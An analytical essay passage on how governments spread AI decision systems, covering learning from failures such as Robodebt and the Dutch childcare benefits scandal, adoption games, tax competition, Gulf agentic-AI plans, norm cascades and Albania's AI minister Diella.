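Success stories have obvious promoters, while a government with a failed system has reasons to stay quiet. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, tested whether American states still learn from one another's mistakes, using welfare-to-work policies between 1997 and 2002. When a policy failed to get people into work or to reduce welfare rolls or poverty in one state, another state with the same policy was much more likely to drop it.

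This is good evidence that governments don't only copy success, though abandonment was more common when the two states were ideologically similar and when the state that could learn from the other had a more professional legislature, which broadly means better-paid members with more staff and longer sessions. Volden made a stronger claim in an announcement from the University of Virginia, Batten School, *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, saying that states learn from failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures". The results of welfare policy are also easier to judge than those of most software, because states routinely count jobs, welfare cases and people in poverty.

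Two scandals over automated welfare checks illustrate how much harder it can be to see that a decision system has failed.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government ran a scheme known as Robodebt, which used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in social security. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone claimed benefits during six months without work and then earned A$26,000 in the next six months, averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported no income. The government then claimed a debt based on the difference, and people had to find old payslips to disprove it.

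Australia's robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Some went without food, and some died by suicide. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the money was due to reach them before the end of 2026.

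Recipients were complaining publicly about Robodebt by the end of 2016, and the national ombudsman criticised it in 2017, but the government kept using averaged income until late 2019. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later uncovered information that lawyers had lacked when they agreed an earlier settlement. Anyone studying Robodebt from abroad would therefore have needed to follow it for years to understand it accurately.

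**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal.** The Dutch tax authority paid parents part of their childcare costs and checked claims for fraud. From 2013 it used a risk model to select claims for officials to examine, and the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials could demand the return of a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing document, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. By early official estimates, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and the number of recognised victims later grew. The harsh treatment began before the model was introduced, so software can explain only part of the harm.

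In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of these families, and journalists exposed much more over the next two years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Nationality's role in the risk model became widely known only around then, about seven years after the authority began using the model.

In both countries, people outside the responsible agencies did much to expose the failure. The agencies' own figures could even have made the failure look like a success. An agency that counts every debt it raises as money saved will count false debts as successes until it has to refund them. In the first example, this would turn the five hidden failures into five reported successes. The open-minded ministry would then see eleven successes and one failure, and its estimate would rise to 13/16, or about 0.81.

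Timing made it hard for the two governments to learn from each other. A ministry looking abroad in 2016 would have found both countries using software to pursue overpaid benefits, but neither country's ombudsman published its criticisms until 2017. After the scandals became public, other governments did not generally give up automated fraud checks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, continued to develop machine-learning tools to flag benefit claims. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits software that assesses eligibility for public benefits, but classes it as high-risk.

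This might still be learning. A government could reasonably keep computerised checks but conclude from Robodebt that it should not average incomes, and from the Dutch case that it should not use nationality to assess risk. It could also have ignored both cases and adopted its safeguards for other reasons. To find out, researchers would need a study like Volden's of failed welfare policies.

### When learning removes bad tools

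In *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, Shipan and Volden (2021) argue that good policies spread and bad ones disappear when governments can observe experiments and have the time, expertise and incentives to learn from them. When policies are complex or politicians are biased, states may rely on competition, imitation or coercion instead, and bad policies can spread.

By these standards, learning should work fairly well for pretrial risk assessment tools. Courts already record whether defendants return for their hearings and whether they face new charges, and the results arrive within months. Some states have given up their tools, although we can't tell from a repeal alone whether lawmakers were responding to evidence. A system that decides who gets a benefit is harder to judge. People it wrongly refuses may never appeal, so the agency can easily count the payments it stopped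 but can't easily tell how many of them it should have made.

Governments could also adopt AI too quickly to learn from each other's results. Australia used Robodebt for about four years before abandoning it. The United Arab Emirates has allowed two years for its planned move to AI agents. If serious errors there took as long to become clear, governments that followed the same timetable would finish adopting agents before they could learn from the first results.

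Rapid progress in AI also gives governments a good reason to discount old failures. An evaluation of a 2024 model may be a poor guide to how one on sale in 2026 will perform, and a ministry could fairly object that modern systems don't need to average a year's income. But some of the harm in both scandals came from the rules around the software. People had to prove that they did not owe money, and officials were slow to believe them. A ministry that buys a more accurate model but keeps those rules will make fewer false accusations, but the people it wrongly accuses will find it just as hard to clear their names.

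## Competition between governments

Governments also copy rivals to avoid losing out to them. If a neighbouring country starts approving factory permits in a day, an investor may build there instead, and the slower country loses the factory even though its permit office works as well as before. This pressure exists only where one government's choice changes what another stands to gain or lose.

### Two adoption games

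Two governments, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a decision system or hold back. The table gives their payoffs in two imaginary games, with A's payoff first.

| What they choose | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A adopts | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| Only B adopts | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Both adopt | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, government A does better by adopting AI decision-making whether or not government B does. If B holds back, adopting gets A 4 instead of 3, and if B adopts, it gets A 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each government gains by breaking it even if it is certain that the other will keep its word.

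The stag hunt differs only in that a government adopting alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because it alone suffers from the early mistakes. A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to adopt if B adopts. Mutual restraint and mutual adoption are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A and adopting is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% will adopt, even though it would prefer that neither did.

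The two games need different policies. In a stag hunt, reassurance is enough. Public registers, inspections or advance notice of new systems could raise p above two-thirds without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government gains 1 by adopting even with perfect information, so an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty greater than 1.

An agreement can sometimes last without the penalty if the governments face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. A government that breaks the agreement raises its payoff by 1 this year and lowers it by 1 in every later year. Restraint can therefore last if each government values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If cheating takes two years to discover, each must value next year's payoff at least 71% as much, approximately. Slow detection is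 a problem for agreements about software because a ministry can hide a new scoring model much more easily than a new tax rate.

Both games assume that mutual adoption is worse than mutual restraint. This is probably false for much government software. Two tax offices, for example, can both gain from getting better at catching fraud. The assumption is more plausible where the benefit comes from outdoing a rival. If two armies both speed up their targeting, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both have less time to catch errors.

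The payoffs are also those of governments, not citizens. A ministry might gladly adopt a system that saves money and makes its decisions harder to appeal, whatever its rivals do. Citizens would then lose influence even though the governments faced no dilemma.

### What happened with tax competition

Tax competition is the best-studied race of this kind. All countries might be better off with higher taxes on capital, but each can attract investment by setting its rate a little below the others'. If they all do this, rates should fall in a race to the bottom. Early research on globalisation predicted a similar race to the bottom in social protection.

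No general race to the bottom followed, according to Gilardi's review of the research. One reason is that governments react to particular rivals, not to the world economy as a whole. One study found that a country that mainly sold coffee to Europe was more likely to sign an investment treaty if other countries selling coffee to Europe had signed one, but not if countries selling steel to North America had. Research on capital taxes also found that competition was strongest among countries with similar positions in networks of investment and exports.

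Domestic politics also affects how governments respond to competitive pressure. A 1998 study found that in economies with little foreign trade and investment, government spending was about the same whether left-wing parties and unions were strong or weak. In highly open economies, spending was significantly higher where they were strong. So exposure to the same world market did not push every government towards a smaller state. Later studies, with better measures of who competes with whom, found that domestic politics also limited cuts in capital taxes.

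Competition may still have had a considerable effect. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinational companies. If one country taxes such a company at less than 15%, others can collect the difference, which removes much of the gain from undercutting them. Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires this kind of change in payoffs. The arrangement is fragile, however. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules.

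If AI adoption works like taxation, each government will watch a few close rivals, and unions, courts and voters will slow adoption more in some countries than in others. But the comparison could understate how long the effects of competition last, because a parliament can raise a tax rate again the next year, while a ministry that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers needs much longer to replace them.

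### How competition can raise standards

In the 1970s and again in the 1990s, California set stricter limits on car emissions. Carmakers complied because they didn't want to lose such a large market. Once a company has paid to redesign its cars, it has a reason to support equally strict rules elsewhere, since it already meets them and its competitors may not. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect and argued that it can also work between countries.

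Gilardi describes two studies that linked a country's standards to those of its trading partners. One examined ISO 14001, a voluntary certificate for companies that agree to manage their environmental impact. Companies were more likely to hold it in countries that traded heavily with places where it was already common, but a country's overall dependence on exports made no difference. The other study found that labour rights improve in countries whose trading partners protect them well. The effect was stronger on labour laws than on how workers were treated in practice.

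In government AI, the effect would mostly work through suppliers. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for benefits software and also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU. A vendor that has to document its system and build in human oversight for European customers might offer the same version everywhere. A ministry in a country with no AI law would then get the same safeguards.

This probably works less well for software than for cars. A carmaker saves money by building one model for every market, but a software company can cheaply switch off an approval step for a customer that finds it slow. Safeguards built in during development, such as testing on representative data, might be harder to remove. The AI Act also exempts military and national security systems, where rivalry between governments is strongest.

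There are also signs that competition is weakening the rules, which matters because a large market can export its standards only while it is willing to keep them. Zhang, Hu and Galligan (2025), in *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0*, summarise a comparison of US, EU and Chinese approaches to algorithmic decision-making. The three started from different concerns (gaps in innovation, lack of public trust and threats to stability), but after 2024 they all moved towards lighter regulation to favour innovation.

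### Where governments meet as rivals

How strongly governments compete to adopt an AI system depends on what it is for. In defence, a rival's adoption can directly reduce a country's security. If one air force can identify targets in seconds, its opponent has a reason to match it, however unreliable the software is. Intelligence agencies face similar pressure, because a rival that can search intercepted messages faster makes everyone else's secrets less safe. Secrecy adds to the pressure in both fields, because even if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt, neither side can easily become two-thirds confident that the other is holding back.

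Governments also compete for investment, and faster permits, licences and customs checks could help them attract it. This pressure is weaker than in defence, because companies also care about wages, taxes, roads and courts, and a slow licence rarely threatens a country's survival. Governments can also speed up licensing by simplifying rules or hiring more staff.

Competition puts little direct pressure on governments to automate welfare and child protection. If Denmark automates its decisions on disability benefits, neither disabled people in Portugal nor the Portuguese treasury is worse off. A risk score for child abuse in one country doesn't endanger children in another. A government that saves on administration could cut taxes, which would put indirect pressure on other governments, but this effect is usually small. If administration takes 3% of a benefits budget and automation saves a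 fifth of that, the saving is 0.6% of the budget.

Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system both belonged to this second group. Both governments built harmful systems for recovering overpaid benefits, though neither had reason to fear that a foreign rival would do this better. Governments can therefore delegate too much even without foreign competition.

Rivalry can also spread from one government function to another because of how leaders think about it. In the issue edited by Zhang and colleagues, Zhenyu Wang studied the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and found that the more sharply a country's political and business elites perceived a race in AI, the more the state invested in its own capacity, including its capacity to enforce rules, raise resources, deliver services and process information. The editors give predictive policing and AI-assisted tax and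 welfare systems as examples, and argue that talk of a race leads governments to apply security thinking to areas they used to treat as matters of welfare or innovation.

If this is right, a minister could defend an automated benefits system as part of the national effort to keep up in AI, even though keeping paper forms would give rival countries no advantage. Wang's evidence is suggestive, but four countries are too few to show how often this happens. Wang acknowledges that cause and effect may also run both ways, since building AI systems can strengthen the belief in a race. A government that has already decided to spend money on AI has a good reason to talk about rivals.

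### The Gulf states' plans for AI-run services

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced ambitious plans for AI agents in 2026. When the UAE set a target of moving half of its government to agentic AI within two years, its prime minister said it would be the first government in the world to do so on a large scale. Ministers and heads of agencies would be judged partly on how quickly they made the change, according to the Dubai Media Office. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 employees. The prime minister's aim, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, is to be "the world's leading government in adopting Agentic AI".

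Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published a draft "AI first" policy for public bodies and asked for comments (Akhbaar24, *توجيه الجهات الحكومية باعتماد سياسة "الذكاء الاصطناعي أولاً"*). The country's communications minister has said every citizen and resident will get a personal AI agent in February 2027 (Akhbaar24, *السواحه*). The UAE's assistant, mira, is due a month later. *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (Al Nowais, 2026) reported its unveiling on 23 November.

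Most of this is still planning. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that one of them described as the operational start of the project's strategic work, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In October, Dubai began a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 public bodies (The National, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026). The UAE cabinet approved the project's full strategy only in late November. Its goals include halving the time government operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90% (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026).

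In July 2026 Ajman, one of the seven emirates of the UAE, announced that an AI agent had completed its first renewal of a trade licence. The business owner gets a notice before the licence expires and follows a link to an assistant in the emirate's app. If the business also has to renew its lease, the assistant directs the owner to that step and then returns to the licence. The owner decides at each main stage, according to Al Bayan's *عجمان تطلق خدمات حكومية للمتعاملين بلا واجهة مدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيل* (2026). The agent coordinates paperwork between departments but has little discretion over who gets a licence.

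The federal cabinet also approved an AI adviser for its own use in September. It has 32 specialised assistants that analyse laws and policies, review what other countries do and make recommendations to ministers. This advisory role puts it on the lowest step of the delegation scale, although it deals with much more important matters than trade licences. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, also reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year. That figure covers all the government's digital services, so it doesn't measure the use of AI agents.

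Some evidence suggests that competition is a motive. The head of Ajman's economic development department said that an easier process for investors would make the emirate more competitive and attractive. Saudi officials publicise their country's position in a regional index of digital government, which it has led for four years in a row, according to *5 factors behind Saudi Arabia’s continued regional leadership in digital government* (Arab News, 2026). The emirates also seem to compete with one another. Ajman advertised its licence service as the country's first, and a partner at the consultancy Deloitte said that Abu Dhabi was well placed to become the world's first "AI-native government". Deloitte was presenting its own AI products for government at the time, and another partner said that getting beyond pilot projects was one of the main difficulties, according to *How Agentic AI could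 reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* (Al Hammadi, 2026).

The Saudi and Emirati launch dates don't show that either government reacted to the other. Both had been digitising their services for years, and more capable agents became available to both at about the same time, so they could have launched close together without competing. Better evidence of competition would be a deadline that one government brought forward after the other's announcement, or cabinet papers that discussed the other's plans.

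The UAE's decision to judge ministers on speed may matter more than anything Saudi Arabia does. A minister who delays a weak system until it is safe could get a worse review than one who launches it on time. The plan provides for a phased introduction with continuous performance assessment, but much will depend on whether a poor result can delay the next phase. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classes the plan as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, and records no harm or malfunction yet.

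### Would states that resist disappear?

Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In their account of companies, a firm that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly and at greater cost, loses customers, and may fail. This selection can change a whole industry even if no manager changes their mind, because the firms with the losing practice go out of business.

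Selection works quickly among firms because they fail often. About half of new American businesses close within five years. States last much longer. Fazal (2007), in *State Death*, counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 died, meaning they lost formal control of their foreign policy, and 50 of the deaths were violent.

Such deaths have become rare since 1945. Counts differ, but the main cases are South Vietnam, East Germany, South Yemen, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, and a military coalition restored it within seven months. Six disappearances in about 80 years, among an average of roughly 150 countries, is a yearly rate of about one per 2,000 countries.

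Suppose that refusing to automate made a state ten times more likely to disappear, raising its yearly risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. After 20 years, about 90% of the states that refused would still exist. If 10% of the firms that refused failed each year, only about 12% would be left after the same period. States that refuse would therefore disappear much too slowly for this to spread AI among governments within a few decades, unless AI makes conquest or collapse far more common than they have been since 1945.

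The pressure on states has to work mainly in other ways, such as imitation, in which a government changes its policy because it expects to lose if it doesn't. Unlike bankruptcy, imitation depends on the government's judgement, which can be wrong. A government may copy a rival's system before anyone knows whether it gives the rival an advantage, or it may decide that the advantage isn't worth having.

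Another is relative decline. If an adopter's economy grows by 3% a year and a resister's by 2%, the adopter gains about 22% on the resister over 20 years. Many countries live with larger gaps than that. If AI raised the adopter's growth to 10%, its economy would grow about 4.5-fold relative to the resister's over the same period, and the resister would have trouble keeping its skilled workers and paying for its defence. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is much more convincing for a gap of this size. East Germany and the Soviet Union both fell far behind richer rivals before they disappeared, although this was only one of the causes of their collapse.

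However, most of that growth would come from companies, laboratories and factories, not from benefits offices. A country could let its businesses use AI freely and still have people decide who gets a pension. It would fall behind only to the extent that slower government held back the rest of the economy. Slow decisions on building permits or drug approvals might do serious economic harm, but it is hard to see how slow decisions on child protection could. A country would therefore lose much more growth by resisting AI in general than by refusing to delegate particular public decisions.

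War is the remaining route, and the harshest. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war forced European rulers to centralise power, raise more taxes and build larger administrations, and that those who succeeded created the modern state. If AI becomes decisive in war, governments may feel forced to adopt it in their armies and in the tax offices and industries that supply them. Wang builds on Tilly's theory but notes that critics think it fits Europe better than other regions and gives war too much weight. Military pressure is also much stronger for a country with a hostile neighbour than for one surrounded by allies, though a powerful ally may press that country to adopt the same systems.

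But Kulveit and colleagues' sentence is about decision-makers, and leaders lose their jobs far more often than states disappear. An Emirati minister who adopts AI too slowly can be replaced. In a democracy, voters could remove a government whose services seem slow and outdated next to a neighbour's. This kind of selection can act within a few years, but it doesn't always favour automation, as when the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal.

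## Adopting AI to look modern and legitimate

Emulation can spread a policy among governments that do not compete, and before anyone knows whether the policy works. Political scientists distinguish the logic of consequences, in which a minister asks what a benefits chatbot would do for claimants, from the logic of appropriateness, in which the minister asks what a modern benefits office ought to have. A minister following the second logic may conclude that the office should have a chatbot even if nobody has checked whether it gives correct information.

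### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Competition could explain this among firms, but schools, hospitals and public agencies also grow alike, even though they seldom close. They called the process institutional isomorphism and explained it largely by the need for legitimacy. An agency needs politicians, funders and the public to believe it is properly run, and it can persuade them by resembling agencies they already accept. In a passage Gilardi quotes, DiMaggio and Powell write that organisations compete "for social as well as economic fitness".

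They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from whoever controls an agency's money or powers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an agency that doesn't know what to do about AI copies one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions. IT managers who took the same courses and attend the same conferences bring the same idea of good practice to the agencies they work for. Mimetic and normative pressure mostly produce emulation, although an agency that copies a successful peer after checking its results is learning.

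Legitimacy tends to matter more as a policy spreads. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied American cities that introduced merit-based hiring between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. Later they predicted much less, because people had come to expect merit hiring of city governments.

### How the burden of proof moves

In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar change among states. They divided the life of a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, into three stages.

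In the first stage, emergence, a few campaigners try to persuade governments that something is right or necessary. Henri Dunant, who founded the Red Cross, did this for the protection of medical staff in war. The second stage, the cascade, begins once enough states have accepted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink put this threshold at about a third of the states that could accept it. Other states then follow because they gain standing by conforming and lose it by refusing. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, few governments now debate whether women should vote.

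Gilardi adds that the burden of proof shifts as the norm spreads. Early on, supporters of a smoking ban have to show that it is needed and workable. After the cascade, opponents have to explain why their town should be different, even though the evidence about smoke may not have changed.

A cascade can also start without campaigners. Gilardi describes Susan Hyde's account of why governments invite foreign observers to their elections. Suppose 50 of 100 governments sincerely want fair elections, and 10 of those 50 have invited observers. Of the 90 governments that have not, 40 are sincere, or 44%, so a government without observers arouses little suspicion. Once 45 of the sincere governments have invited observers, only 5 of the remaining 55 are sincere, or 9%. A government without observers now looks like it plans to cheat, so even governments that do plan to cheat have a reason to invite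 them. By 2006 observers were present at more than 80% of elections in countries where democracy was not yet secure.

The norm that a modern government uses AI is already well past the one-third mark, at least among rich countries, since 35 of 36 OECD countries report some use. The narrower norm, that a modern government lets AI make decisions, is still emerging. For the broader norm, the burden of proof has begun to shift. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) reports that participants at a May 2026 meeting on AI in emerging economies concluded that in overstretched public services "the risk of non-adoption is comparable to the risks of deployment". Officials who accept this have to justify delaying adoption as well as going ahead with it.

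Adoption counts alone can't show that governments are following a norm. Gilardi and two colleagues tried an indirect test on health-care reforms in OECD countries. If emulation was driving the reforms, governments should have paid less attention to evidence about results as the norm grew stronger. Instead, they paid more attention to other countries' results over time. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by checking whether late adopters care less than early ones about what the software achieves.

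### Who carries the norm, and who pays

Several kinds of organisation tell governments what a modern state does with AI, and some of their funders sell it.

**Readiness rankings.** Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments, has ranked countries on their readiness for AI since 2017. Canada's publicly funded International Development Research Centre supported early editions. The index gives credit for having a national AI strategy, so a government can improve its score by publishing one, even if it never carries it out. A report that Google commissioned from the accounting firm PwC sorts countries into four types instead of ranking them: Explorers, Infra Ready, Governance Ready and Leaders.

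Canada introduced the first national AI strategy in 2017. Taxpayers usually pay for these documents, though foreign aid sometimes helps, as when Germany's development agency supported Rwanda's. Officials can cite a strategy when they ask for money, and neighbouring countries can try to match it.

**International meetings.** Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign Office, held the May 2026 meeting in partnership with the Foreign Office and Google. Leaders from Latin America, the Middle East and Africa attended. The opening remarks drew on the PwC report, which Google paid for, and on a framework from Google, which sells cloud computing. The framework's first recommendation is that governments adopt cloud-first policies. Wilton Park also suggests that governments could use PwC's four types as a starting point for assessing their own readiness.

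Although the meeting promoted sales, participants also wanted binding rules for high-risk systems, a named person responsible for every AI-supported decision, and ways for citizens to appeal. They urged governments to measure what AI does for citizens instead of counting pilot projects. If officials took this advice home, the meeting spread norms of caution as well as adoption.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) in time for an international AI summit in India, with a foreword by the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry. The paper warns that countries that fail to spread AI through their economies and public services "risk being locked into a subordinate position". The institute works directly with governments, and its biggest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud and AI services to governments.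 But the institute also gives advice that is less convenient for suppliers, telling governments to agree exit terms to avoid long-term dependency and not to publish strategies that aren't tied to a budget.

Governments pay most of the consultants' bills, and consultants earn more when governments want more projects. A study of Canadian officials measured how much influence consultants have.

### What officials say persuades them

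Madan and Ashok (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, tested DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures on people working in or for Canadian public administration. They surveyed federal, provincial and municipal organisations between April and June 2022 and got 272 usable responses. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated what drives their organisation to adopt new technology and how much they thought AI would help the organisation, for instance by speeding up applications or reducing errors. Madan and Ashok then interviewed 38 people, including some survey respondents, to explain the results.

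| Pressure | Link with perceived benefits of AI | Link with pressure from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' demands and expectations | 0.21* | 0.13* |
| Politicians and oversight bodies | 0.02 | 0.32* |
| Imitation and competition | 0.07 | 0.32* |
| Professional contacts | 0.06 | 0.29* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The first figure means that when pressure from citizens was one standard deviation higher, perceived benefits were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. No other pressure had a significant link to perceived benefits. Consultants were linked to all four pressures, but their direct link to perceived benefits was only 0.04 and not significant.

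In interviews, officials described consultants pitching to politicians and showing executives stories of savings in other places. One adviser said senior officials read about AI in business magazines and concluded "we've got to do that too". But most interviewees thought such pressures were weak, because few other agencies had a working system to show. Consultants were persuasive mainly when they offered a solution to a specific problem.

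Officials under more pressure to imitate their peers rated AI barely more highly than others did, which partly counts against emulation. If officials had valued AI because their peers had it, the difference should have been larger. A government that wants AI to clear a backlog of applications can also judge the tool by whether the backlog shrinks, so it is more likely to drop one that fails.

There are three reasons not to conclude more than that. The survey asked whether AI was beneficial, but emulation means adopting something regardless of its benefits. A manager who doubts that a chatbot would help may still buy one because every other department has one. The measure of imitation was also poor, because only one of its three questions was about other government organisations. The other two were about economic and demographic change. Finally, the estimate for imitation is imprecise, with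 a plausible range of about −0.09 to 0.22. That range includes 0.21, the estimate for citizens' demands, so the study doesn't establish that citizens' demands matter more than imitation.

The survey's timing also matters, because it closed about five months before the release of ChatGPT, when many Canadian agencies had pilots but few had AI in daily use. Madan and Ashok expect imitation and professional norms to become stronger once AI is widespread, as happened with merit hiring in American cities. Nobody has yet repeated the study to test this.

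The European Commission's *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (2024) covers a wider area and comes closer to measuring adoption. It asked 576 public managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden how many AI projects their organisations had planned or carried out. Citizens' needs again stood out among the external factors, and in-house expertise mattered among the internal ones. Both surveys, conducted on different continents, therefore point to demand for better services. However, both rely on officials' accounts of their own organisations, and officials are more comfortable citing citizens' needs than a wish to look modern.

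### Albania's AI minister

Symbolic adoption occurs when a government announces an AI system but hardly uses it. Emulation makes this likely because a government that mainly wants the reputation that comes with AI gets much of it as soon as it announces a system, while a working system costs more and can fail in public. One Canadian interviewee described AI projects in government as "little boutique experiments" that people celebrate before they disappear. In the same survey, organisations that were only piloting AI rated its benefits no more highly than organisations without any AI did.

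The best-known possible case is Diella, Albania's AI minister. It began in 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents through the government's online services portal, and Microsoft helped develop it, according to the magazine Global Finance. According to official figures from that September, it had helped issue 36,600 documents. On 11 September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement. Rama promised that procurement would become "100 percent free of corruption", according to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The government also planned AI assistants for 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026.

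A week later, Diella appeared on screens in parliament as an avatar in traditional dress and gave a short speech. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that they boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. According to the broadcaster DW, Rama is directly responsible for Diella, so a human politician remains accountable for what it does.

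Diella's work in procurement is much harder to find. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, an EU-funded policy paper, Brojka (2026) concluded that the announcement was still political communication. Brojka understood that the national IT agency, which developed Diella, would buy a different AI system for procurement. A 2024 amendment to the procurement law already allowed AI to help draft tenders, handle complaints and monitor contracts, but in May 2026 Albania still had no approved AI strategy. In September 2026 the IT agency was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

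The timetable is unclear. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister expected AI to enter procurement that autumn. A government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the minister's target as autumn of the following year. In November, Rama told a Paris forum that the aim was to run procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

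On 17 November, Rama presented a new procurement model, and Diella appeared in a video message. The transcript in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* is the clearest evidence of how far the project has got. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage. It is supposed to gather companies' records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders no longer have to, and to oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the government's introduction to the speech, people will still make the decisions.

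Fourteen months after the appointment, Diella had worked as a chatbot and delivered a speech and a video message, but the system in which it was supposed to oversee tenders did not exist. Albanian procurement had meanwhile changed through older methods. Rama said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025.

Albania was the first country to appoint an AI minister, so it was not copying another country's, but it may be emulating a broader idea of a modern European state. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, describes the appointment as an apparent attempt to display innovation and "EU-minded modernity" during the accession talks. In his November speech, Rama also stressed that Albania had the highest procurement score in its region, 81 out of 100, in an assessment by SIGMA,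 a joint programme of the EU and the OECD. Corruption is a real problem in Albanian procurement, though, so the government could want to improve the system as well as get credit for doing so.

### From display to delegation

Symbolic adoption may do little harm. As long as Diella evaluates no bids, a losing company can complain to the same officials as before. An avatar is also easy to retire, since no department depends on it. An announcement could even delay real delegation if it satisfies voters and foreign partners who wanted to see a sign of progress.

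It can still mislead other governments. Suppose that four of 30 governments in a region use AI to evaluate tenders and another six have only announced that they will. An observer who relies on press releases counts ten adopters, a third of the region, which is roughly where Finnemore and Sikkink place the start of a cascade. The norm could then spread even though only four governments use AI this way. Other governments in the western Balkans are watching Albania with curiosity and caution, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and some observers there worry that politicians will use avatars as scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

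An announcement can also make real delegation more likely at home. Albania's procurement law already permits AI at several stages but doesn't specify who is liable when it goes wrong. Because the government has publicly promised results, it will face questions if nothing follows. An official who wants people to keep evaluating bids may have to argue against a policy the prime minister has presented internationally. Similarly, some governments invited election observers for appearances and then had to deal with critical reports.

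If Albania actually uses AI to award tenders, Brojka warns that a model trained on past tenders may learn to favour companies that won through hidden corruption, and that its apparent neutrality would help make the result seem legitimate. People would then find it harder to challenge an award than when they could blame an official.

Even if people make the decisions, as promised, how much they delegate to Diella will depend on how the finished system is used. If it only flags suspicious bids, it will be on the lowest step of the delegation scale, like Brazil's Alice. If it ranks the bids and officials have to justify choosing any but the first, its ranking will set a default, as pretrial scores did under Kentucky's law. The rule for overriding the software will therefore be a better guide to Diella's power than its title.

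## Pressure from powerful states, funders and exporters

Albania may want to impress the EU, but the EU can also pressure Albania directly, because Albania has to adopt the EU's detailed rules on public procurement before it can join. The EU can therefore press Albania to reform its tenders. Those rules don't require a government to use AI to award contracts, though, and Diella was the Albanian government's own idea.

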